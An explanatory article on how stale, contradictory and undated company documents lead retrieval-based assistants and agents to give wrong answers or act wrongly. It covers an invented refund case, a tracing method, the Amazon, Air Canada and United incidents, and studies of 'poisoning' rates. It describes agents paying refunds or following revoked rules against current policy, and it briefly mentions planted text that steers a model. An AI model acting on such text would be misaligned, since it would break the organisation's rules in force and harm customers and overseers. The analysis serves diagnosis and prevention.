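# Outdated and contradictory company documents as a cause of AI assistant errors

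## Assistants that work from company documents, and what goes wrong with the documents

Many companies now run assistants that answer questions using the company's own policies, help pages and procedures. These assistants use a large language model, a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. The model's training rarely covers a particular company's returns rules and cannot cover a change made last week, so the assistant usually looks up the rule when someone asks. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the request and gives them to the model to answer from.

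Some assistants only answer questions, while agents can also act through software, for example by issuing a refund or changing a setting. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a standard test, τ-bench, in which customer-service agents look up orders, modify bookings and process refunds under written rules. Companies already use such agents to serve customers, adjudicate disputes and operate internal systems, according to Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) in *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*.

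These assistants search large document collections. *$\tau$-Knowledge* (2026) tests agents on a simulated bank's knowledge base of 698 documents. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) covers a real police department that has only about 84 policy documents, but they break into nearly 20,000 passages. Few people will ever read all of that, so a search tool is useful, but errors in the text also last a long time.

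### From document to prompt

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each file into passages, called chunks. By default, OpenAI's retrieval service uses chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the next. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the text and vectors in an index, the searchable copy that the assistant queries.

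Microsoft's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* describes the index as a separate store whose fields duplicate or represent the source content. If someone corrects the original document on the intranet, the assistant keeps retrieving the old wording until the index refreshes. OpenAI also warns that search results may include text from a deleted file for a short period after its removal.

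When a request arrives, the software converts it into a vector too and looks for the chunks with the closest vectors. This works well for finding text on the same topic. In an example from OpenAI, the question "When did we go to the moon?" scores 65% similarity with a sentence about the July 1969 lunar landing, though the two share no words, and only 28% with a sentence about eating a moon cake.

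Products usually add steps around this core. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the guide to an older interface with a shutdown date of August 2026, describes a tool that rewrites the question, splits a complex one into several searches, runs keyword and semantic search together, and uses a re-ranker to reorder the passages before the model receives them. The tool then adds up to 20 chunks to the prompt.

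In the last step, the application pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, next to the question and an instruction to answer from the sources. OpenAI's sample code passes the file's identifier, name and text, but no date, status or owner. A file name like "returns_2023.pdf" may hint at the document's age, but only if someone happened to include the year. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe a similar practice in agents' stored memories, rather than document indexes. In what they call the standard application pattern, the timestamp and "revoked" flag stay in the database and only the text reaches the model.

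### A retailer and its four documents

In an invented example, a retailer's 2023 returns policy allows refunds within 60 days of purchase. A new policy, effective 1 March 2026, reduces this to 30 days. Nobody updated the help article on the website, and one sales region keeps the 60-day window because a contract there guarantees it. The assistant's index contains both policies, the help article and the contract.

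| Document | Refund window | Standing in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy, 2023 | 60 days | No longer in force |
| Returns policy, 2026 | 30 days | In force since 1 March 2026, except in the contract region |
| Help article | 60 days | Still online, with no date and no owner |
| Regional contract clause | 60 days | In force, in one region only |

All four lead to the same refund for orders up to 30 days old, and none allows a refund after 60 days. They disagree only on orders 31 to 60 days old, so a team that tests the assistant with last week's orders will not find the problem.

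### Why similarity cannot pick the rule in force

The usual measure of closeness between a question's vector **A** and a passage's vector **B** is cosine similarity:

cos θ = (**A** · **B**) / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖)

The score approaches 1 as the two vectors point the same way. Both vectors come from wording alone, but whether a rule is in force depends on something outside the wording, in this case a decision that took effect on 1 March. The text of the 2023 policy did not change that day, so its vector and its score against any given question stayed the same, even though the policy was no longer in force. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses the term "temporal applicability" for what the score leaves out, which is whether a recommendation still applies at the time of the question. Knowing when a document was written is not enough to determine this.

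*Knowledge Graph RAG* (Chakraborty and Guha, 2026) gives an example from construction. A 2020 base contract requires Grade 25 concrete. A 2022 amendment replaces that clause with one requiring Grade 30, and a 2024 addendum replaces the amended clause with one requiring Grade 40 for the station box. When someone asks which grade to use for the station box, an ordinary search returns all three clauses because they all closely match the question, and their relevance scores don't show that the 2024 clause cancels the others.

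Numbers make the problem worse, because a policy change often alters only one number. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 synthetic financial questions. Each question set a threshold and had two candidate answers, identical except for a number that met the threshold in one and missed it in the other. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two-digit whole numbers, such as the number of days in a refund window, the average was 52.5%. The test sentences were about shares and stakes, so the exact percentages may not apply to company policies. Even an embedding that perfectly separated "30 days" from "60 days" would not show which one the company now intends.

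Naming the version in the question does not reliably help. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked a standard system about the stability of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a software platform. The search also returned passages from versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2, and the passages disagreed. *TEMPS* (2026) traces this kind of failure to the language encoders used in the search, which were not trained to make temporal distinctions. A re-ranker may not correct it. The one Microsoft describes reorders results by how well their meaning fits the question, which is still a measure of relevance. Developers can attach a date to each file and filter by it, as OpenAI's service allows, but someone first has to supply the right date.

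### Four faults in the documents

A document is *stale* when it was once correct but no longer applies, in whole or in part. The 2023 returns policy is a simple example. Partly stale documents are trickier. In the construction contract, the clause on concrete grades no longer applies, but the clause on curing times a few lines below still does. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outdated passages from "distracting" ones, which resemble the question but never contained its answer. An outdated passage did once contain the answer, so it tends to match the question about as well as the current rule does.

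Documents are *contradictory* when nobody can meet all their requirements together, which is how Baker and colleagues define a conflict. In the police department they studied, one section prescribes a two-hour refresher course each year and another a four-hour one. Neither section looks wrong until it is compared with the other. Contradictory rules can also be worded differently. One of the department's rules bars narcotics officers from wearing uniform off duty, while another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. A similarity search starting from one did not find the other among its 20 nearest neighbours.

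*Redundant* documents state the same requirement more than once. Baker and colleagues call two texts redundant if one can be deleted without losing anything, and only similar if a reader needs both. Redundancy does little harm while the copies agree. The retailer's help article duplicated the policy from 2023 until the end of February 2026, then became stale when someone revised the policy but not the article. Redundancy builds up through ordinary office work. Sediqin and Thoppanahalli (2026), in *GVD*, describe repositories in which staff revise, replace and re-upload guidelines, so the same content recurs in different wording and newer versions refine or contradict older ones.

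An *ungroomed* document has no recorded owner, date or status. Its content may be correct, but neither people nor the software can determine whether it is. In its guidance for developers, IBM recommends attaching details such as version, effective date, authoritative owner and region to each document. It warns that without such work, retrieval treats a high-risk policy and an informal wiki page as equals.

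One document can have several of these faults at once, and missing records make the other faults harder to tell apart. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disagreements caused by an outdated source from disagreements between sources that present opposing views. When a source is outdated, the sensible response is to prefer the newer one, but that requires a date. A reader who has only the undated help article and the 2026 policy cannot tell whether 60 days is an old rule or a competing one, so somebody has to ask the returns department.

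### Rules that differ because their scope differs

The regional contract clause allows 60 days where the 2026 policy allows 30, but both are right because they cover different customers, so the clause has none of the four faults. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs its model to treat texts that differ in region, period or subgroup but fit together as complementary information, and to label opinions or research outcomes as conflicting only if the claims are incompatible "within the same scope and time window". *BioDivergence* (2026) makes the same distinction for medical research. It labels two claims a "direct contradiction" only if they remain incompatible once the conditions match, and a "contextual contradiction" if a difference in patients or methods explains the disagreement.

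The same test works on company rules, where the question is whether one customer could fall under both rules on the same day. The clause applies only to customers in the contract region, so there is no conflict. If someone deleted it as a conflict during a clean-up, the assistant would refuse refunds that the retailer owes under contract.

The model can also receive a rule without its scope. If a long contract names the region only in a heading at the top, the chunk with the 60-day sentence may not include that name. The prompt then contains a promise of 60 days with no regional limit.

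### What can come of it

In the mildest case, the assistant simply gives a wrong answer, such as telling someone that their refund window is 60 days when it is 30. An employee might check the answer before relying on it, but a customer probably won't.

An agent takes a wrong action when it changes something it should have left alone, or changes it in the wrong way. For example, it might wrongly pay out money, close an account or grant access. The cause may have nothing to do with documents, as when an agent mixes up two order numbers and refunds the wrong order.

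An agent can also break current policy while following a company document exactly. Shen and colleagues built their tests around this case. In one scenario, a revoked policy lets a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000 and its replacement forbids it; in another, the old rule lets one reviewer approve a software release. The researchers count acting on the revoked text as a policy violation whatever the practical consequences, because the replacement is the rule in force. This breach is harder to spot than a plain mistake because the agent has obeyed everything it received, and a supervisor who asks for the source will get a real company document containing the rule.

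An agent's results and its compliance with policy need separate checks. According to *CXBench* (2026), an agent can reach the correct outcome and still violate policy, for instance by processing a return the customer was entitled to without first getting explicit confirmation.

Two other failures can produce similar errors. A model may invent a rule that no document supports, and comparing the answer with its sources can expose this. An attacker may also plant text in a document to steer the model, and checking where the text came from can catch it. Shen and colleagues point out that a revoked policy passes every check of its origin because the organisation wrote it.

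### One refund, step by step

On 10 June 2026, a customer outside the contract region asks the retailer's agent for a refund on a kettle bought on 26 April. The 30-day policy applies because the purchase and the request were both made after 1 March. The order is 45 days old, so the agent should refuse.

The agent first looks up the order in the sales database, the system of record for purchases, and gets the right date. It then searches the index for the refund rule. All four documents concern refund windows and score well. The help article ranks first because it uses the words customers use. The 2023 policy and the regional clause follow, and the 2026 policy, written in drier prose, comes fourth. The re-ranker scores the documents by how well they fit the question and doesn't change the ranking. To save cost, the application passes on only the top three passages, which is within the three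 to five that IBM recommends.

The model receives three passages, and each allows 60 days. The heading that named the region was left out of the chunk. Since 45 days is within the 60-day window, the agent calls the refund tool. The tool confirms that the order exists and that the customer paid for it, but it does not check the window because its designers left that to the agent. The agent sends the money with a friendly message explaining that purchases qualify for a refund for 60 days. The message is a wrong answer, and the payment is a wrong action that breaks the policy in force, even though every passage in the prompt supported it.

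Including a fourth passage might have corrected the answer about the refund. The prompt would have contained the 30-day rule, but three other passages would have contradicted it, and none of the four would have had a date. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, a single outdated document often caused the model to answer incorrectly when it otherwise got the answer right.

If the customer had lived in the contract region, the same three passages and the same arithmetic would have led to a refund that the retailer owed.

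## Tracing a wrong answer or action back to a document

An investigator works backward from the answer to the prompt, then to the index, then to the document, to find the earliest point at which the wrong rule appears.

1. Recover the answer or action. For an answer, this means the question, the exact reply and the time. For an agent, it means the instruction it sent to the company's software, including the account and the amount, and what the software returned. If the company keeps no transcripts, a customer's screenshot may be the only copy.
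2. Recover the passages the model saw. The best evidence is a saved copy of the whole prompt, with the passages in their original order, the instructions, and the name and version of the model. Without it, an investigator can only repeat the search, and the index may have changed since. The links under an answer are a poor substitute, because a model can cite one passage and take the rule from another.
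3. Find each passage in the index. Check when the software last refreshed it and whether the cut between passages removed anything important, such as a heading that limited the rule to one region.
4. Open the original. If it contains the current rule while the index still holds the old one, the document is fine and the refresh failed.
5. Find the owner and ask whether the rule applied to this person on this date. If the document has no owner, that is a finding in itself, and someone in the responsible department has to answer instead.
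6. Look up the rule in force in the system of record, as it stood on the day of the event. Policies change between a complaint and its investigation. Someone at the retailer who checks a February refund against the March policy will find an error where there was none.

The last step sometimes shows that the assistant was right, which ends the investigation. Otherwise, the trace shows that the wrong rule was in the prompt. This doesn't prove that the rule's presence there caused the answer, because the model could have taken the same rule from its training or its instructions.

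### Swapping in the correct document

To test whether an outdated passage caused the error, the investigator copies the saved prompt, replaces the passage with the current text, changes nothing else and runs both versions. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run of each version proves little. If the model answers wrongly in 18 of 20 runs with the old passage and in 1 of 20 with the new one, the old passage was clearly a cause. If the original prompt no longer produces the error at all, perhaps because the supplier has updated the model, the comparison can't show whether the passage caused it.

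Duplicate passages can make this test misleading. If three passages state the old rule and the investigator replaces only one, the other two may still cause the error, leading the investigator to blame the model. It is safer to replace all three, confirm that the error goes away, and then restore each old passage by itself to see which ones cause the error.

Editing the prompt also skips the search, and a correct document won't reach the model if the search ranks it too low. A second test therefore puts the corrected document into the index and asks the question again. If the assistant is an agent, both tests need to run in a practice copy of the company's software so that they don't take real actions, such as issuing refunds.

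If the error persists when every passage is correct, the remaining possible causes are the model and its instructions. The instructions are quicker to check, and someone may have typed the old rule into them months ago. The investigator can then ask the question without any passages. If the model gives the same wrong rule, it is probably either guessing or repeating something it learned in training, perhaps from an old copy of the company's website.

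| What the investigator finds | Likely fault | Where to start the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The original is right but the index has the old wording | The index did not refresh | The refresh process |
| The original is outdated, and the error goes away after the swap | A stale document | The document and all its copies |
| The passage is right but has lost its region or period | Scope lost when the software split the file | The way the software splits and labels text |
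| Every passage is right and the error persists | The model or its instructions | The instructions, then the model |
| No passage contains the rule the assistant gave | The model inferred or invented it, or the instructions contain it | The instructions, then tests with the passages removed |

A successful swap shows that the document was one cause, but there may be others. A refund tool that checked the purchase date would have stopped the retailer's payment whatever the documents contained. Accounts of real failures often name a single cause, and the cause they name depends a good deal on who gives the account.

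### Amazon, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Roytburg's (2026) Fortune article, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One of them kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours.

Amazon said in a public statement that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, according to the statement, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI". It blamed a user error by an engineering team, and its own systems for letting the error spread further than it should have.

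AI has a larger role in the press account. Roytburg relates that, according to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a review meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first assertions.

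The deleted line and Amazon's statement conflict less than the headlines suggest. They can both be accurate, because the line concerned a pattern over months and the statement concerned a handful of outages in one week. The point that matters most here is undisputed, since Amazon itself brought up the outdated wiki.

Amazon said an engineer acted on advice drawn from an outdated wiki, but it did not specify the advice, the wiki page, the correct procedure, the change the engineer made or which outage resulted. Fortune's headline links the retail site's crash to the wiki, but that six-hour outage may have had a different cause.

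The word "inferred" is also ambiguous. The page may have contained an instruction that was once right, which the tool passed on, or the tool may have drawn a conclusion that the page never supported, even when it was new. Correcting the page would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Rerunning the tool with a corrected page would help show which one occurred, but Amazon has not published such a test. The company says it updated its internal guidance afterwards, which is consistent with either explanation.

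Even by Amazon's account, at least four things contributed to the incident: an old page, an AI tool that relied on it, an engineer who followed the tool's advice, and systems that let the mistake spread. Calling the incident "unrelated to AI" is defensible only if the engineer and the systems count as causes but the page and the tool don't. The incident is still the best public evidence that an outdated document can contribute to an operational failure through an AI tool, because Amazon had the least to gain by admitting it.

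### Air Canada and responsibility for contradictory statements

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website with a policy that did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduced rate within days, and was still writing to the airline about it in February.

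The tribunal's decision does not establish that a stale document caused the error. An old policy may have survived in the chatbot after someone changed the webpage, but the tribunal noted that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been fixed text that an employee had written earlier, correctly or incorrectly. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, calls the policy "fabricated" and presents the case as an example of a system that fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible, but the tribunal did not find that either.

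The trace starts well with Moffatt's screenshot of the reply, but the passages behind the reply, if there were any, are unknown. The last step is also incomplete, because Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never submitted the relevant part. The tribunal had the webpage, but only the airline's word for what the contract contained.

The tribunal could still decide who was responsible. To succeed in a claim of negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care and had carelessly given them inaccurate or misleading information, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the chatbot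 was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Air Canada also argued that the correct information was available one click away. The tribunal answered that the airline had not explained why its webpage was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. Many assistants now put links to their sources under each answer. These links may not shift the risk of an error to the reader, since a link to the correct policy did not protect Air Canada from liability.

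The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Of that, 650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost, and the rest was interest and fees. This is a small-claims decision from British Columbia, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. Air Canada also lost partly because it brought so little evidence, and an airline that produced its tariff might have had a better defence. The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, so a company that could show how it checks its chatbot's answers would at least have an argument.

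The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) expressed a similar expectation in a 2023 report on chatbots in banking. It wrote that customers "rightfully expect to receive timely, straightforward answers", whatever technology the bank uses. This describes what customers are due but does not settle who pays when an answer is wrong.

### United Airlines and a rule with exceptions

In September 2026, NBC 5 Chicago reported in *AI chatbots are taking over customer service* that a United Airlines chatbot had said a credit was valid for five years, when it expired sooner. United explained that the expiry date depends on how the customer received the funds.

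If that explanation is right, five years may be a current rule that the chatbot applied to the wrong credit. United's TravelBank, an account where customers keep money for future flights, has such a rule. Travel on Points' *United TravelBank Expiration Glitch*, a post on a travel-rewards site, says the funds normally expire five years after deposit but mentions exceptions, including a perk that comes with a hotel credit card. That exception could easily be in the card's terms, which a search about expiry might not return.

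A stale document would produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone doesn't show whether the document is stale. The investigator should ask the rule's owner whether five years still applies to anyone. If it does, the document should stay, like the retailer's regional clause. The fix is then to keep the exceptions attached to the rule, or to have the assistant ask where the funds came from before it answers.

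TravelBank also shows why the last step of a trace needs care. For several days around the start of 2026, customers' accounts displayed a 12-month expiry date while the same page still described the credits as valid for five years. Doctor of Credit's *United TravelBank Expiration Date Glitch* (2026), a post on a personal-finance blog, attributed this to a display fault. United's support staff had told customers the same, and no credits had been reported to the blog as actually expiring early. The fault has no known connection with the chatbot's answer. But an investigator who checked a five-year answer against the account screen during those days would have marked a correct answer as wrong, because the screen looked like the system of record but showed the wrong date.

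### Misalignment or poor data quality

An AI system is misaligned, in the broad sense, when it does something other than what the people responsible for it want. People disagree about whether failures like Amazon's count as misalignment, and the answer affects who has to fix them.

Amazon's statement is close to the data-quality view, although it mostly blames the engineer. On this view, the model did its one job, which was to answer from the company's documents, and it would have given the right answer if it had been given the right document. A new employee who read the same wiki would have made the same mistake, and nobody would conclude that the employee had the wrong goals. Calling the error misalignment might also lead a company to replace the model without telling the person who should have updated the page. The next model would then read the same outdated page and give the same advice.

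The opposing view is that the company wanted an assistant that follows the current rule, not whatever text the search returns. The two kinds of assistant behave differently only once a document goes out of date. In Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Jon Iwry, a fellow at the business school's Accountable AI Lab, blames the tool at Amazon as well as the wiki. Iwry argues that the tool gave confident advice because it misinterpreted stale documentation, and that this reflects a basic limit of language models, which predict text without understanding consequences.

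That last claim is too sweeping to rest on one outage with so few published details. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the tool misinterpreted the page or repeated it accurately. But the case against the tool doesn't depend on that claim. An experienced engineer who finds an old wiki page will usually check with someone before changing a live system. If a tool turns the page into confident advice without mentioning its age, the engineer loses the cue to check. An assistant that is safe only with perfect documents is not fit to run, because no large company keeps every page current.

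Much of the disagreement about fault depends on what was in the prompt. If the passage reached the model without a date or status, and nothing else in the prompt contradicted it, as in the retailer's refund case, the model had little reason to doubt it. The fault then lies with the documents and with whoever designed the software around them. If the prompt contained a date or a notice of replacement and the model ignored it, the model handled the evidence badly, though better documents would still have prevented the error.

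One more rerun can show whether the error came from the model or from the lack of any record that the document had been replaced. The investigator leaves the outdated passage in place and adds its date, the name of the document that replaced it, and the new rule. If the answer is now correct, the missing record caused the error. If the model still follows the old text, the problem is with the model, and cleaning up this one document will only hide it.

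"Misaligned" seems a fair description of the system as a whole, since it acted against what the organisation now intends. None of the three cases offers evidence that a model was pursuing its own aim. It is unclear whether the model in the Amazon case ignored a warning it had been shown, because Amazon has not disclosed whether the wiki page carried a date.

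## How readily models follow an outdated document

In the retailer's refund case, nothing in the prompt contradicted the 60-day rule, and the model's training could not have covered the new rule. The effect of an outdated document is less obvious when the model's training did cover the current answer. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. The researchers took the old and new answers to each question from dated official sources.

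### The poisoning rate

The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then asked those again with one outdated document in the prompt. The "document" was a single line containing a year and the old recommendation. The poisoning rate is the share of the kept questions that the model now got wrong:

P = (1 / |E|) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ*], summed over every question i in E

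E is the set of questions the model answered correctly unaided, and |E| is the number of questions in that set. ŷᵢ is the model's answer with the outdated document, and yᵢ* is the current answer. The bracketed term is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 otherwise.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered 42 of the 60 software questions correctly on its own. With the outdated line in the prompt, it got 7 of those 42 wrong, so its rate was 17%. The rate excludes the 18 questions it missed at the start and therefore measures how often an outdated document turns a right answer into a wrong one, not how often the assistant is wrong overall.

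The main comparison used medical questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. In the neutral version, the prompt described the line only as retrieved documentation from a certain year. Llama abandoned 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen 19 of 51 (37%). A second version added the instruction "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". Llama then abandoned 35 correct answers (66%) and Qwen 38 (75%). These included every answer the models had abandoned in the neutral version, plus 19 more for each model.

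The researchers also described the old line as the "most current" documentation. Without the instruction, this label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had no clear effect on Llama. With the instruction in the prompt, the label had no detectable effect on either model.

With the instruction, both models did worse in medicine than in any other subject. Without it, Llama still did worst in medicine, but Qwen did slightly worse in law and platform policy than in medicine. Outside medicine, the effect of the instruction was smaller and less consistent. In this table, the "told to follow" columns combine the instruction with the "most current" label.

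| Subject | Qwen 7B, neutral | Qwen 7B, told to follow | Llama 8B, neutral | Llama 8B, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

Platform policy is the closest of the four subjects to a company's own rules. Larger models were not clearly safer there. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B both had rates of 41% with the instruction. These figures are based on 37 to 51 questions per model and on an automatic judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human graders on 84% of a sample of policy answers, compared with 96% in medicine and law. As a starting estimate, a company would do better to use the range of 15% to 54% than the 75% from medicine.

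### Why telling a model to follow the documents makes this worse

Most companies instruct their assistants to answer from the retrieved sources. Without this instruction, the model may rely on training data that could be years old, or invent a rule. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current document for each of 87 medical questions, with the same instruction to follow it, every model gave the current answer to at least 86. The current document corrected 97 to 100% of the answers that the models had got wrong without a document.

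The instruction applies equally to current and outdated text. If a model learned the current answer in training, that training is its only evidence against an old document, and following the instruction means disregarding it. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context compliance" for when retrieved text controls the answer even against what the model learned in training. In the paper's worst case, which used common misconceptions rather than outdated rules, a standard RAG system answered only 15% of questions correctly.

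The wording that Ahmed and colleagues tested is stronger than the usual "answer only from the sources", because it specifies what to do in a conflict. They did not test the usual wording, but when they used a milder one that asked the model to "consider" the documentation, the medical rates still rose from 34% to 45% for Llama and from 60% to 68% for Qwen. The usual wording probably raises the rates too, though by an unknown amount.

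Removing the instruction is a poor remedy for a company assistant, because the model has no knowledge of the company's rules to fall back on. Changing what the instruction gives priority to is more promising. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and Wu gave coding agents instruction files whose conventions differed from those in the existing code. The agents followed the files in 90.1% of choices. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agents to prioritise the existing code, they tended to follow the code instead. The added sentence worked because the agents could see the code. Similarly, an assistant told to prefer the rule in force needs information in its prompt that shows which rule that is.

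### GPT-5.5

An outdated document can mislead even a model that answers nearly all the questions correctly without it. Ahmed and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, which answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly unaided, depending on the subject. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%), 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

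The appendix for these results does not specify the prompt. It was probably the one instructing models to follow the document, since that wording appears across the paper's behavioural tests. If so, GPT-5.5's 89% should be compared with the 66 to 91% that the four open models reached in medicine under the same instruction, which would make it about as vulnerable as they were. Comparing it with the 30% and 37% from the neutral prompt would make the newer model look far worse than the evidence supports. In platform policy, two of 15 answers were overturned, which is encouraging, but 15 questions are too few to rely on.

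### Old and current passages in the same prompt

Ahmed and colleagues gave the model one document at a time. Company searches often return the old rule and the new one together. Ouyang and colleagues had studied that situation in March 2025 with their HoH benchmark. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and looked for sentences in which a fact had changed. For instance, the Master of the Horse, an office in the British royal household, was Lord de Mauley in the first copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the second. A language model turned each change into a question with an old and a current answer. The benchmark has 96,124 questions, and the researchers tested models on 10,000.

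An answer scored 1 point if it was correct, 0 if the model said it was unsure, and minus 1 if it was wrong, which the paper calls "harmful". An assistant that always declines to answer scores zero, and one with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero. This scoring suits questions about company rules better than plain accuracy does, because a customer who hears "I'm not sure" can ask someone else.

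The next table shows the share of harmful answers. Except in the column without passages, every prompt also contained two distracting passages.

| Model | No passages | Current passage | Current and old passages | Old passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 4% | 15% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 5% | 19% | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 4% | 20% | 69% |

Giving the models only an old passage did much more harm than giving them no passage. Without passages, the models mostly responded that they were unsure, and Qwen declined 97% of the questions. With only an old passage, they gave confident wrong answers. The passage contained a clear answer and the models had no way to detect that the fact had since changed, so only a better search or a better document collection could have prevented those errors.

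The models' errors were harder to excuse when the prompt contained both old and current passages, because every passage carried the date of its last change, and the prompt gave today's date and asked for the most up-to-date answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that adding an outdated passage lowered performance by at least 20%. With seven passages in the prompt, replacing one distracting passage with the outdated one lowered the score by 24 points for Llama 70B, 32 for Llama 8B and 37 for Qwen. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested on 1,000 questions, also lost 24 points.

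Those drops are for passages in order of relevance, and changing the order made a large difference. With the newest passage first, Llama 70B lost only 13 points. Qwen did far worse in that order. Its score fell to minus 2.77, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. It did best with the oldest passage first. A company that changes its model may therefore need to retest the order of the passages, even if no document has changed.

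Recognising an old document doesn't reliably stop a model from using it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama 8B to classify the medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones "superseded". When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, it still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers. The labels are weak evidence of understanding, though, because it also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents superseded. In further experiments, the dates alone changed the models' answers little, but explicitly stating when the old rule ended helped the larger models a great deal.

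### The rise from 10.2% to 66.1%

Writers on bad company documents often quote a more dramatic figure, a rise in errors from 10.2% to 66.1%. It comes from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post by Rashtchian and Juan (2025) about research at Google. Gemma, one of Google's smaller open models, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context, meaning no retrieved text, and to 66.1% with "insufficient" context.

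An outdated document can still be sufficient context. The underlying paper, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), defines text as sufficient if someone could draw a plausible answer from it, and explicitly allows that answer to be incorrect. Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. By this definition, the retailer's 2023 policy would be sufficient on its own, because it gives a clear answer of 60 days. The same applies to a question Rashtchian and Juan mention, how many food allergens US labels must list. The answer has been nine since the addition of sesame in 2023, but an older page listing eight would still be sufficient, even though the answer it gives is now wrong.

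The figure is more relevant here when a prompt contains both the 60-day and the 30-day rule and nothing to show which applies, because that would count as insufficient context. But the experiment did not separate contradictory text from incomplete text. The two percentages also appear to cover different sets of questions. In the paper's charts, the result without context covers a whole dataset, while the result with insufficient context covers only the questions whose retrieved text was insufficient. Those questions may have been harder. On a smaller, hand-labelled set of questions, the same version of Gemma gave wrong answers to 34.6% of those with insufficient context.

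Models decline to answer less often once they have some text to work from, and this finding does carry over to outdated documents. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. That fits the pattern in the Wikipedia experiments, where models that had answered "unsure" gave an answer once they had any passage on the right subject. A figure for outdated documents should come from those experiments or from Ahmed and colleagues, not from the 66.1%.

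### What changes inside a company

The poisoning rate is hard to apply directly to a company assistant, because it counts only questions that the model can answer unaided. Hardly any model knows a particular retailer's refund window, so almost no question would qualify. The Wikipedia test is a better guide because the models knew few of the answers, even though the facts are public. The facts changed in the second half of 2024, after the training data for the Llama models ended in December 2023, and without passages the three models answered between 1% and 9% of the questions correctly. A company assistant is in roughly the same position. When the models had only outdated passages, they gave the outdated answer most of the time.

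Ouyang and colleagues took their outdated passages from earlier versions of the same articles. They list this as a limitation because old information on the web comes from many different places. But it makes the test more realistic for a company, where an old policy is usually an earlier version of the current one.

Other differences are harder to judge. A one-line document has no heading, scope or notice of replacement. A real policy may have all three, which could help the model, but it may lose them when the software splits the file. Both experiments also used one outdated text at a time, while the retailer's index had three passages allowing 60 days and one allowing 30. Neither experiment shows what a model does when old copies outnumber the current rule, but the extra copies are unlikely to help.

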